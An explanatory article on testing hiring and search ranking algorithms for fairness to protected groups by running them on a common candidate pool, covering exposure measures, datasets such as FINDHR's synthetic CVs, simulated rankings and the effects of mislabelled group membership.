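# Comparing ranking algorithms for fairness to protected groups on a common pool of candidates

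## What it means to compare rankers on one pool of candidates

When a recruiter enters a job description, a ranking algorithm scores everyone in a database or a pile of applications and lists them from best match to worst. The average job posting has more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), so recruiters may never look at those near the bottom. If older people, women, foreigners, disabled people or LGBTQ+ people are ranked there more often than others, the software has put them at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

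One way to check whether ranking algorithms are fair to protected groups is to have each algorithm rank the same candidates for the same job, then compare where each group ends up.

### One job and six applicants

*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a ranker as a tool that takes in a set of candidates and returns the same candidates in order. This definition doesn't require machine learning. It covers a keyword search, a formula that adds up test scores, and a large language model told to sort six résumés.

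Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of a website with six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. These six are the candidate pool, the fixed set that every ranker has to order. Each applicant has a merit score, which search-engine researchers call relevance. The men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers looking for such an engineer would find the applicant suitable. In a real benchmark, the merit score is the benchmark's own rating of how well someone fits the job, and researchers evaluate the rankers against it. Gender is the protected attribute, a trait that should not count against anyone, either by law or because whoever designed the comparison decided so. If the employer plans to interview three people, the top k is the first three places,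 so k is 3.

Places on a list differ in value because people read from the top. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines position bias as the share of users who examine the item at a given place, which researchers can measure with eye-tracking or estimate by swapping items between places. Exposure is the attention a candidate would receive at that place. Singh and Joachims use 1/log(1 + j) for place j, a curve that is conventional in search-engine evaluation but not based on observing recruiters. The values below use base-2 logarithms and appear beside two possible orders of the six applicants.

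| Place | Exposure | Order by merit score | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | man, 0.80 | man, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | man, 0.79 | woman, 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.50 | man, 0.78 | man, 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.43 | woman, 0.77 | woman, 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.39 | woman, 0.76 | man, 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.36 | woman, 0.75 | woman, 0.75 |

When candidates are ranked by merit score, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get about 45% less exposure, while the average difference in merit is 0.03. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but their formula gives about 45%.) In the alternating order, the averages are closer, at 0.63 for the men and 0.47 for the women. The critical review *Fair ranking* (2022) makes the general point that a small difference in estimated relevance can become a large difference in attention.

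### Why tests for classifiers do not carry over unchanged

Much of the research on fair algorithms concerns classifiers, programs that answer yes or no for each case. A classifier with a pass mark of 0.70 would pass all six engineers, and adding a seventh applicant would not change their results. In a ranking, however, only one item can hold first place, as *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) points out. If a man with a merit score of 0.775 joins the pool, every woman drops a place. The women's average exposure falls from 0.39 to 0.36, although neither they nor the ranker have changed. Zehlike and colleagues consider this dependence of each outcome on all the others the crucial difference between learning to rank and classification.

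The usual tests, such as comparing selection rates between groups, therefore need adapting. A classifier has one selection rate per group, but in a ranking the rate depends on where the reader stops. In the order by merit score, none of the three women make a shortlist of three, one makes a shortlist of four, and all three make a list of six, so the groups' selection rates are as unequal as possible at a cut-off of three and equal at a cut-off of six.

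Another test is whether qualified people are selected at the same rate in every group. If all six engineers qualify and there are three interviews, three qualified people miss out under any ranker, so the test can only measure how those misses are divided between groups. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, conclude that fairness definitions made for classifiers transfer imperfectly to shortlists, and they combine nine measures instead of relying on one.

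### What a common pool holds fixed

Suppose one company's ranker puts four women in its top ten and another company's puts two. If women made up half of the first company's applicants and a tenth of the second's, the first ranker underrepresents women in its top ten and the second overrepresents them. Differences in list length also make rankings harder to compare. In eight preregistered experiments, Barnea (2026), in *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, found a persistent preference for options from shorter lists. People would rather hire someone ranked 3rd out of 12 than someone ranked 6th out of 24, though the relative position is the same.

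When two rankers order the same pool of candidates for the same job, the mix of applicants cannot explain a difference in how high the rankers place each protected group.

Zehlike and colleagues give an example with university applicants. Four men and four women apply, and four applicants will get an interview. A ranker that adds up school grades and two test scores puts one woman in the top four. A ranker that predicts results in science and technology degrees also puts one woman in the top four, but a different one. A ranker that predicts results in the humanities puts at least three women in the top four, with a man and a woman tied for fourth place. The pool is the same each time, so the difference in the number of women comes from the rankers. This doesn't settle whether any of the rankers is unfair, because they predict different things and a university might reasonably want any of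 those predictions.

The inference also requires the rankers to work from the same information. In *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had four language models and two older neural rankers order the same Wikipedia articles, but gave the language models only the titles and the older rankers the full text. A gap between the language models and the older rankers could therefore come from the input as easily as from the ranker.

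Audits of live products lack this control. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026) collected results from LinkedIn's search for recruiters across many occupations and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. This shows the results as recruiters see them, but the auditor has no second ranking of the same people for comparison.

Agreement between rankers is weak evidence that they are fair, because a comparison reveals only differences, and a bias they all share produces none. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) tested six rerankers, which reorder the results of an earlier search, on the same 500 Wikipedia articles per query. In one set-up, their scores on nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting the most relevant items first, ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. Their scores on AWRF, which also runs from 0 to 1 and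 rewards group exposure close to a chosen target, all fell between 0.337 and 0.344. These similar AWRF scores don't rule out a shared bias. Samuel and colleagues note that developers had trained all six on relevance judgements alone, with no fairness objective, which could have given them one.

Comparing rankers on one pool also can't reveal bias in how the pool was gathered. Samuel and colleagues point out that if the earlier search fetched few articles about some part of the world, reordering the results can't add the missing ones. Hiring has the same problem, because candidates are gathered, or sourced, before they are screened. Fabris and colleagues warn that biased early decisions can leave later samples that misrepresent some groups. If the recruiter's search never returned an older engineer, that engineer is missing from every ranking in the comparison, and the omission doesn't lower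 any ranker's score. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a check called coverage, which is the percentage of available job seekers whom the search engine returns or whom recruiters contact. Computing it requires data on people outside the pool.

### Three questions that get confused

Asking whether a ranker is fair to women can mean any of three things, and the same ranker can do well on one and badly on another.

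The question may be whether women rank lower than their share of the pool would imply. Women are half of the six engineers but none of the top three, so the order by merit score gives them less than their share. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, lists two ways to measure this, neither of which considers merit: a group's share of total exposure, and its share of the top k relative to its share of the pool. The top-k measure suits cases where getting onto the shortlist matters but the order within it does not.

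Another question is whether equally qualified women and men are ranked in similar positions. The answer depends on the merit scores and on what counts as "equally" qualified. Every man in the example has a higher score than every woman, so by exact scores the ranker has made no mistake. But if the employer regards anyone above 0.70 as qualified, all six candidates are qualified and men still get every interview. The scores themselves may also reflect bias. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the women's deficit of 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being biased.

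Wang and colleagues' results show how much these two readings can differ. When the four language models ranked long lists of articles for a neutral query, articles about women and about men got nearly the same average exposure, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.03. The researchers then gave the same models pairs of articles, one about a woman and one about a man, both relevant to the query. Llama 2 put the article about the woman first 1.9 times as often as the one about the man, while Mistral 7B did so 0.4 times as often. Perhaps a long list that mixes relevant and irrelevant articles hides a preference that appears when a model compares two matched articles.

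Third, the question may be whether a candidate's place would change if only their gender changed. Suppose the engineer with 0.77 stays fourth under a man's name. Then the ranker's handling of names did not cause the all-male shortlist, though proxies may have contributed. Proxies are other information that correlates with a protected attribute, such as a language or a foreign university. Conversely, a fairness-aware ranker, which its designers have adjusted to meet a condition on how groups are placed, may give women their share of places by moving them up because they are women.

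Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, had eleven rankers order the same 4,019 invented freelancer profiles to test whether the rankers reacted to candidates' identity. All eleven were embedding models, which turn each text into a string of numbers and score a candidate by how close the profile's numbers are to the job's. The team then switched the grammatical gender in copies of some profiles. In English, no ranker moved a profile by as much as half a place on average. In French, where job titles and adjectives carry gender, the average move ranged from 106 to 525 places depending on the ranker, though most of the movement was far below where a recruiter would look. An English-only pool would therefore have shown almost no difference between the rankers on this test.

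Yashwant and colleagues further separate the effects of identity. Changing a candidate's name may change their rank without changing who is shortlisted, and any changes to the shortlist may or may not mostly disadvantage one group.

### From the first measures to language-model rankers

The measures began with Yang and Stoyanovich's *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016). They started from the idea that outcomes in a ranking are relative rather than yes-or-no, so a place in the top five is at least as good as a place in the top ten. They compared a protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, and gave the early cut-offs more weight.

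They also ran what amounts to an early common-pool comparison. On records of close to 7,000 criminal defendants from the news organisation ProPublica, ranking by a software-generated risk score came out at 0.44 for race, on a scale where 0 is parity and 1 the worst possible. Ranking the same defendants by their number of prior arrests came out at 0.23. (The top of such a list is a bad place to be, but the measure treats too many and too few alike.)

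Singh and Joachims shifted the focus from shares to exposure in 2018. In 2021, *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* tested rankings on human readers. Its 1,079 online participants each picked four people from sets of three women and seven men. The order came from the ranker of the odd-job marketplace TaskRabbit, a fairness-aware algorithm from LinkedIn, or chance. The fairness-aware order helped the women, but how much depended on the job and the candidates' profiles.

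Shared test collections then let outsiders enter their own rankers. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes one from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations. Every entrant ranked the same English Wikipedia articles for the same queries, and the organisers scored relevance and group exposure together. Wang and colleagues took articles from this collection and its 2021 predecessor for what they call the first fairness benchmark of language-model rankers. Samuel and colleagues used the 2022 collection to test models that write out their reasoning before ranking. A good part of what researchers know about language models as rankers therefore comes from encyclopedia articles and may not hold for résumés. Jouanneau and colleagues brought the design back to hiring in November 2026, with a merit score for each of 1.6 million pairings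 of a profile with a project description or search query.

### The steps of a comparison

The order of the steps matters. A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the rankings can choose the one that flatters a favourite.

1. Choose or build the pool and the job openings, and find out who is missing.
2. Record which groups each candidate belongs to.
3. Give every candidate a merit score for every job, from a source independent of the rankers.
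4. Set the target distribution, meaning the share of exposure or of places that each group would have in a fair ranking.
5. Fix k, the attention curve and the measures, for quality as well as fairness.
6. Run every ranker on the same candidates, with the same text and the same job description.
7. Change only the signals of identity in copies of some résumés, and run the rankers again.
8. Check whether the differences exceed what chance would produce. Jouanneau and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their project descriptions and recalculated the results for each.
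9. Take the result to the decision it is meant for, such as which ranker to buy, how long to make the shortlist, or what to report to an auditor.

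## Choosing or building the pool

Hardly any public dataset combines job descriptions, profiles that a ranker can read, merit scores and group labels. Companies seldom publish CVs because they are full of personal details. Many of the datasets researchers can download come from other fields, such as lending or university admissions.

### Real, donated, synthetic and simulated pools

Real records contain spelling mistakes, odd job titles and career changes that invented ones tend to lack. *Introducing the Djinni Recruitment Dataset* (Drushchak and Romanyshyn, 2024) presents more than 230,000 anonymised candidate profiles and 150,000 job descriptions, released under an open licence. The profiles come from Djinni, a Ukrainian job platform, and are mostly for IT work. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) notes that some of the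 texts mention the candidate's age, gender, religion, or marital or military status. A tester would know a candidate's group only if the candidate had chosen to state it.

The EU-funded project AEQUITAS (2024) lists a dataset of real CVs and the science and technology jobs to which the company Akkodis matched them, but only approved users can open the files.

Donated CVs come from volunteers who also answer questions about themselves. This is one of the few ways to learn a candidate's sexual orientation, religion or disability, which CV datasets almost never record. However, donors are few and self-selected, and the promises made to them limit what anyone can publish.

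Synthetic résumés reveal no real person's information, and their makers can decide what goes into them. FairCVdb, for example, contains 24,000 invented résumés balanced by gender, ethnicity and type of work, each with an unbiased merit score, a gender-biased score and an ethnicity-biased score. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trained rankers on the gender-biased scores, because an employer's past records would probably carry such a bias, and kept the unbiased scores to check the results. Real records don't allow this check, since nobody knows what the scores would have been without the bias. But a ranker that works well despite the bias planted in FairCVdb may still fail with the kind found in a real company.

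Jouanneau and colleagues compared eleven rankers on freelancer profiles that are also synthetic but more closely based on a real market. They derived 134 occupations and the skills for each from 660,000 profiles and 124,000 projects on the freelance platform Malt, then had a language model write new profiles to match. The synthetic profiles have a vocabulary of about 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in a real sample of the same size, and are longer than the real ones but have fewer paragraphs.

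To check whether the invented data was useful, the team also trained one ranker on it and tested the ranker on real past interactions from the platform. Its nDCG rose from 0.42 to 0.54, while training on real data brought it to 0.57. This is good evidence that the profiles capture which skills suit which projects. The test didn't check whether men's and women's profiles differ in the ways real ones do, so it provides no evidence about fairness.

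Simulated rankings are ordered lists of group labels, without candidates. They are useful for testing a fairness measure before anyone applies it to a ranker.

### The datasets that researchers reuse

Zehlike and colleagues complain that papers on fair ranking rarely justify their choice of dataset, beyond saying that it was available and had scores to sort by. They call these reasons technical rather than conceptual. Few papers explain whether anyone collected the data for ranking, or whether the task shows the kind of unfairness that the paper's fairness definition is meant to address.

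Their list of datasets supports this. It includes 1.3 million flights with the airline's name as the protected attribute, 357 astronauts grouped by what they studied at university, and the 400 richest Americans, of whom 27 are women. If an algorithm reorders flights correctly, its code may be correct, but we learn little about whether it would treat job applicants fairly.

The table covers the datasets most relevant to hiring or most often reused. Details of the first four come from Zehlike and colleagues, and details of the rest come from the sources already named.

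| Dataset | Size | Protected attributes | Source of merit score | Faults for comparing rankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 people | Gender, age | Amount or duration of credit | Built for a yes-or-no credit decision; a bigger loan is not a qualification |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants | Gender, race | Software's prediction of reoffending | No job; the score is itself an algorithm's output |
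| XING | 40 profiles for each of 54 searches | Gender, guessed from first name and photo | Researchers' formula using education, experience and popularity | Very small; popularity may reflect earlier rankings |
| IIT-JEE | 384,977 students | Gender, birth category, disability | Marks in an entrance exam | No CVs or work history; a single exam in 2009 |
| Common Crawl biographies | About 400,000 people | Gender | None; each has an occupation label | Short texts that show what people do, not how well they fit a job |
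| FairCVdb | 24,000 résumés | Gender, ethnicity | Supplied, with and without bias | Invented; contains only the bias its makers added |
| Djinni | 230,000 candidates | Those mentioned in the text | None | Mostly IT; many candidates' groups unknown |
| Malt | 4,019 profiles | Gender | Language model | Invented; technology work and European languages only |
| Saldivar and colleagues | 1,730 CVs | One per CV | None | Invented; several groups missing |

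The XING entry is easy to confuse with the profiles that the job platform XING supplied for the 2016 and 2017 RecSys contests. Those profiles are partly artificial and have no demographic data.

IIT-JEE, the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology, is the only dataset in the table that both records disability and includes disabled people. It is also by far the largest of the datasets with a merit score. But it contains marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry rather than CVs, so it can't be used to test a ranker that reads CVs. If the exam was harder to sit for some disabled students, their marks already reflect that disadvantage, and a comparison that uses the marks as merit scores would treat it as lower ability.

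These pools are also poorly suited to testing fairness by age. Researchers using German Credit set the line between "younger" and "older" at 25 or 35, so results for its older group are almost no evidence about job seekers in their fifties. IIT-JEE doesn't help either, because its candidates are students.

A dataset that isn't about hiring can still suit a ranking comparison. Zehlike and colleagues describe one from a Chilean engineering school, with about 650 students in each of five years. The task is to predict students' first-year results from an admissions test and school grades. All the ranker's inputs were known before the students started, and the merit score comes from their later performance, so it doesn't depend on any of the rankers. The protected attributes are gender and whether the student went to a private or public school.

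### From 1,139 donations to 1,730 synthetic CVs

Saldivar and colleagues set out to build a pool specifically for testing hiring algorithms, as part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in algorithmic recruitment. From June 2023 to May 2024 they asked people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland to donate up to two CVs each and fill in a survey about themselves. They received 1,139 complete donations containing 1,211 CVs, more than two thirds of them in Spanish.

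Half the donors were women, and half were between 26 and 45. The donors included 192 LGBTQ+ people, 229 members of ethnic minorities, 179 people who felt foreign where they lived, and 84 disabled people. LGBTQ+ people, ethnic minorities and disabled people were more common among the donors than in the European workforce, which is useful in a fairness test. Office and computer workers were also more common, probably because the campaign ran online.

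The team generated new CVs rather than publishing the real ones with names removed, because a career history can identify someone even without a name.

1. **Clean the originals.** The team removed names, addresses, photos and contact details by hand and machine-translated the CVs into English where necessary. A commercial service turned each CV into a structured record, and the team corrected the errors.
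2. **Separate the information.** They divided the records among three unlinked tables. One held the CVs and the donors' attributes, without the names of employers or universities. Another held each donor's combination of universities, workplaces and skills. The last listed the universities and workplaces found in each sector for a given group, such as women in IT, provided at least five CVs belonged to it.
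3. **Choose whom to imitate.** A request to the generator specifies a sector, a length of experience and at least one personal attribute. The generator goes ahead only if at least 20 real CVs match. (Elsewhere in the paper the rule is more than 20.)
4. **Decide how long the CV should be.** For each requested characteristic, the generator looks at how many entries the matching CVs have in a section and fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that never produces negative numbers. It draws a number from each curve and combines them, for example by taking the mean. The skills section stops at 12 entries.
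5. **Fill in the sections.** The generator pools the entries of the matching CVs and inserts universities and workplaces from people in the same sector and group. It checks that the result doesn't match, or nearly match, a real donor's combination. Next it groups similar entries, picks a first degree at random and may add further degrees from the same group. It does much the same for jobs, keeping them in date order and within the requested years of experience. For skills, it takes those most strongly associated with the chosen degrees and jobs.
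6. **Check the result.** Software compares each new CV with the donated ones to make sure it doesn't resemble any of them too closely. A research assistant then rated each CV from 1 to 5 for whether the career made sense.

The team removed donated CVs that were duplicates, in unusable formats, missing content or very long, which left 948 to work from. The generator produced 2,218 new CVs, and the team kept the 1,730 that scored at least 4.

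This last filter may affect fairness. The assistant was told to reject CVs with sharp changes of direction, such as a graduate in web design who works as a motorcycle mechanic, or a chief executive who later becomes an accounting assistant. Such careers do exist, as the authors accept, and may be more common among migrants whose qualifications an employer doesn't recognise, or people who change work because of illness. If so, the filter removed some of the CVs that rankers are most likely to misjudge.

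### How closely they resemble the originals

Saldivar and colleagues compared the synthetic and donated CVs on one characteristic at a time, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Characteristic | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.01 |
| Ethnic minority | 0.04 |
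| Job sector | 0.12 |
| Age | 0.14 |
| Feeling foreign | 0.20 |
| Years of experience | 0.22 |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.25 |

A low figure for gender shows only that the two sets have a similar share of women. The synthetic women's careers may still differ from those of the real women, which matters if a ranker reacts to career history. According to the paper, good synthetic data should match the original on several characteristics together, but the published figures don't measure this.

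They also asked 300 crowdworkers to tell the two kinds apart. Each saw ten CVs in a plain format, five donated and five synthetic, and judged whether each was real. After the team removed 14 careless or hurried submissions, accuracy was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost 90% of the synthetic CVs passed as real with at least one of their three evaluators, but random guessing would produce 87.5%.

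The paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. It reports that crowdworkers had a 0.52 chance of correctly identifying a real CV and a 0.55 chance of mistaking a synthetic one for real, which implies an accuracy of about 48%. The overall figure comes out right if 0.55 is instead the chance of correctly identifying a synthetic CV. Under either reading, the crowdworkers could barely tell real CVs from synthetic ones.

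For comparing rankers, this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The crowdworkers were not recruiters, and a ranker may pick up regularities that people miss. A stronger test would run the same rankers on the donated and the synthetic CVs and check whether each group ranks similarly in both. The paper does not include this test, and the ethics protocol requires the team to destroy the donated CVs after publication.

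### What the 1,730 CVs can test

Each CV records only one protected attribute, so a CV generated for a woman has no recorded age. The dataset is therefore a collection of smaller pools, and a tester interested in gender can use only 270 of the 1,730 CVs.

| Attribute | CVs | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 270 | Half women, half men; no non-binary people |
| Age | 180 | Mostly 40 or younger |
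| LGBTQ+ | 242 | About 6% LGBTQ+, or 14 or 15 CVs |
| Ethnic minority | 297 | Half from a minority |
| Feeling foreign | 301 | About 12% foreign, or 36 CVs |
| Religion and disability | 440, by subtraction | Only Christians; only non-disabled people |

The gender and minority sets are the most useful, since both are evenly split and have well over 100 CVs in each group. The LGBTQ+ set is much less useful. A random ranking of its 242 CVs would leave every LGBTQ+ candidate out of the top ten more than half the time. A test also usually concerns one kind of job. If IT workers are as common in the LGBTQ+ set as in the whole dataset, it contains about 30, of whom perhaps two are LGBTQ+.

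The last row can't test anything, because a comparison needs people on both sides. That is a quarter of the dataset.

The rule of 20 explains most of these gaps. The 84 disabled donors were a reasonable number for a survey, but the generator needs 20 with the same sector and length of experience. Even if all 84 had worked in the dataset's six sectors, an even split across those sectors and four bands of experience would put only three or four in each combination. The same rule prevented the team from generating anyone with two recorded attributes, such as an older woman, so the dataset can't be used to test intersectional groups.

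Religion is harder to explain this way. Only Christian profiles survived, yet 491 donors said they were secular or not religious, and the form had an option for them.

The CVs have no names or photos, so the pool tests whether a ranker reacts to proxies for gender. If a ranker puts the women's CVs below the men's, it must be reacting to the universities, employers, job histories or skills, because the CVs contain little else. The pool can't show how a ranker reacts to a woman's name unless the tester adds names.

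A tester would also have to add job descriptions and merit scores. Without merit scores, the tester could see that one ranker places minority candidates lower than another does, but not which ranker's placements better match the candidates' qualifications.

Saldivar and colleagues propose the dataset as a standard for testing rankers before employers use them, but they don't compare any rankers on it. Later comparisons are hard to find. In *Project “FINDHR”*, AlgorithmWatch reports a different use of the project's artificial CVs, which was to develop methods against discrimination.

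Other FINDHR datasets look similar but serve different purposes. *Shortlisted CVs* (Fabris, Rus, Saldivar et al., 2025) contains profiles shown to people in orders based on fitness for the job, discrimination or compensation for discrimination, along with the shortlists those people made. The constructed profiles vary in skills and signals of identity, and the dataset's description does not link them to the 1,730 CVs. *Synthetic data for recruitment* (Iommi, 2025) is a separate set of invented job offers and CVs.

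Access is another obstacle. The 1,730 CVs are free, but only for researchers at established EU institutions who sign an agreement not to try to identify donors, so an employer choosing between two products can't simply download them.

### Simulating a pool to test the measures

A tester with only 14 LGBTQ+ candidates can use simulated rankings to check how a fairness measure behaves with so small a group before running any ranker. *FairRankTune* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2023) is a free Python toolkit with a generator for such rankings. The generator takes the group sizes and a setting called φ (phi) and returns rankings that are more or less fair, where fairness means giving each group its share of good places.

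The generator fills the list from the top, choosing at random which group gets the next place. At φ = 1, each group's chance equals its share of the pool. Lowering φ raises the smallest group's chance. If that group makes up a share *p* of the pool, its chance of getting the next place is

(1 − φ)(1 − *p*) + *p*

and the other groups divide the remainder in proportion to their size. For groups of 20%, 30% and 50%, this gives:

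| φ | Smallest group | Middle group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once a group has no members left to place, the generator adds everyone else in blocks, from the smallest remaining group to the largest.

The "unfair" end of the scale therefore always favours the smallest group. If disabled people are 5% of the simulated pool, the most unfair list puts all of them first, which is the opposite of what someone studying discrimination against them would want. These lists can still test a measure that treats over-representation and under-representation near the top alike, but a measure meant to show which group is disadvantaged also needs lists that put the smallest group last.

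The direction of φ also needs checking. In the algorithm, φ = 1 is fair, but Cachel and Rundensteiner describe rankings at φ = 0.9 as biased in a demonstration with law students. It's worth generating and inspecting a list at each end of the range before relying on either description.

An older generator by Yang and Stoyanovich can put the protected group at the top or the bottom, but it handles only two groups. Its setting is the chance that the next place goes to a protected candidate, so the fair value is the group's share of the pool, such as 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of the candidates. Many researchers use a cruder method. They give every candidate a random score and sort by it, which gives no control over how unfair the list will be.

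None of these methods can show which of two rankers is fairer, because the generator sets the order and the simulated candidates have no CVs for another ranker to score.

### People missing before any ranking starts

A pool can leave out a whole group even if it has good merit scores and complete group labels. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, conducted as part of FINDHR. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

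Not one candidate was aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

Some difference between the two figures would be unsurprising, since a labour force includes people who have jobs and aren't looking for another. But that probably doesn't explain a count of zero in five years of records. Galdón-Clavell considers whether older people didn't register, whether searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or whether someone cut off the ages when preparing the data. The audit couldn't determine which, so it doesn't prove that the agency turned older people away.

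The question is difficult to settle because of how the agency searches. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into keywords and filters for TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns the matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them. Analysts can filter by age and sex, but nobody records which filters they used or which candidates those filters excluded. How TalentClue matches and ranks profiles is also secret, even from the agency.

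The omission of people aged 55 or over wouldn't count against any ranker tested on these candidates. If the tester based the target distribution on the pool, the target for that age group would be zero, and a ranker could get a perfect AWRF score for age.

Exclusion can also be partial. In the same audit, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, but the vacancies they were matched to had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women were matched to lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. Comparing how rankers order candidates within each vacancy would miss this gap, because it arises when candidates are matched to vacancies. The records have no data on skills or experience, so they can't show how much of the gap reflects differences in qualifications.

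Unlike the 1,730 synthetic CVs, the agency's records include people with more than one recorded attribute. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women, the widest gender gap in any age group. This gap would not be visible in a pool that recorded only age or only gender for each candidate.

### A checklist for judging a pool

- **Purpose.** Write down why this pool suits this job and this kind of unfairness. If the only reason is that the data was easy to get, keep looking.
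- **What the rankers will read.** Make sure the candidates have the kind of information that the rankers use in practice. Exam marks won't test software that reads CVs.
- **Merit scores.** Find out who or what produced them. Don't use scores from one of the rankers in the comparison, or scores that depend on how visible people were in an earlier ranking.
- **Missing people.** Compare each group's share with an outside figure, such as the labour force or the full list of registered job seekers. Treat a zero as a problem to explain before going any further.
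- **Filters.** Get a record of every search term, filter and cleaning rule that came before the pool. If possible, keep the people who were removed, so that someone can count them.
- **Numbers per job.** Count each group among the candidates for a single job. A dataset with thousands of people may have two from the group in question.
- **Combinations.** If the comparison is meant to cover older women or disabled migrants, check that the same record contains both attributes.
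- **Signals of identity.** List what could reveal a person's group, including names, pronouns, photos, universities and career gaps. A ranker can't react to a signal that the pool doesn't contain.
- **Realism.** Read some candidates from every group. In a synthetic pool, look for career changes, untidy writing and other things that the generator or its reviewers may have removed.
- **Access and age.** Check who may use the data and how long it has been public. Jouanneau and colleagues warn that future language models may see a public benchmark during training, which would inflate their scores.

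## Recording who belongs to which group

To find out where a ranker places women, older people or disabled people, a tester has to know which candidates belong to each group. The rankers don't need this information, and most pools don't include it.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct method is to ask people, but usually few answer. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, according to Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* Members choose whether to respond for different reasons, so those who do may differ from the rest, and the company can't assume that its rankers treat the other 94% the same way. The form can also cause errors. If it offers only "man" and "woman", a non-binary person can't answer correctly.

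Another method is to guess a person's group from their name, photograph or address. These guesses are wrong more often for some groups than for others. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, checked five guessing tools against North Carolina voter records and a set of labelled face photographs. The tools tended to label members of minorities as white, and the one that analysed faces tended to label women as men.

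Some tools also return no answer for some names. In *Hidden or Inferred*, Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024) gave three commercial services the names of 992 professional basketball players, 78% of them men. The last column shows the share of wrong labels after the team counted everyone without an answer as a woman.

| Service | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
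| Gender API | 94% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Behind the Name | 75% | 1% | 24% | 17% |
| Namsor | 40% | 0% | 60% | 47% |

Namsor made no mistakes on the 397 players it classified. But 464 of the other 595 were men who ended up with the wrong label, so nearly half of the final labels were wrong. An accuracy figure that leaves out unclassified names is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a tester's final labels.

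The third source of labels is the benchmark's author, who writes a résumé for an invented woman and labels it "woman". The label can't be wrong, but the résumé may reflect the author's idea of a woman's career more than any real one. Some authors also guess labels for real people, as in the XING dataset, and these guesses are subject to the same errors as any others.

A self-report isn't always the best choice. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Airbnb uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because hosts act on what they perceive. Similarly, if a tester wants to know whether a ranker penalises foreign-sounding names, how a name sounds matters more than the candidate's citizenship. But the tester does need to know citizenship to find out whether foreign citizens get fewer interviews.

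### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose a ranker shortlists 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points, but 15% of each group are labelled as the other. The people labelled "men" are then 85 men and 15 women, and 47 of them make the shortlist. The people labelled "women" are 85 women and 15 men, and 33 of them make it, so the measured gap is only 14 points.

With two groups of equal size and the same error rate *e* in both, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). This factor is 0.7 at 15% error and zero at 50% error, where the measured gap disappears.

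Small groups fare worse when group membership is recorded incorrectly. In the table, the true selection rates stay at 30% and 50%, while the group's size and the kind of error vary.

| Situation | Disadvantaged group's measured rate | Other group's measured rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Equal groups, 15% of each mislabelled | 33% | 47% | 14 |
| Group is 10% of the pool, 15% of each mislabelled | 42.3% | 49.6% | 7.3 |
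| Group is 10% of the pool, half its members don't disclose | 30% | 48.9% | 18.9 |

In the third row, a pool of 1,000 has 100 minority candidates. The tester correctly labels 85 of them, but also labels 135 of the other 900 as minority. Most of the candidates labeled as minority therefore belong to the majority, and the measured gap shrinks by almost two thirds.

Non-disclosure distorts the comparison much less than wrongly labelling people as members does, because everyone labelled as a member is one. This holds only if members who disclose rank about as well as members who don't. Non-disclosure also leaves fewer known members to measure.

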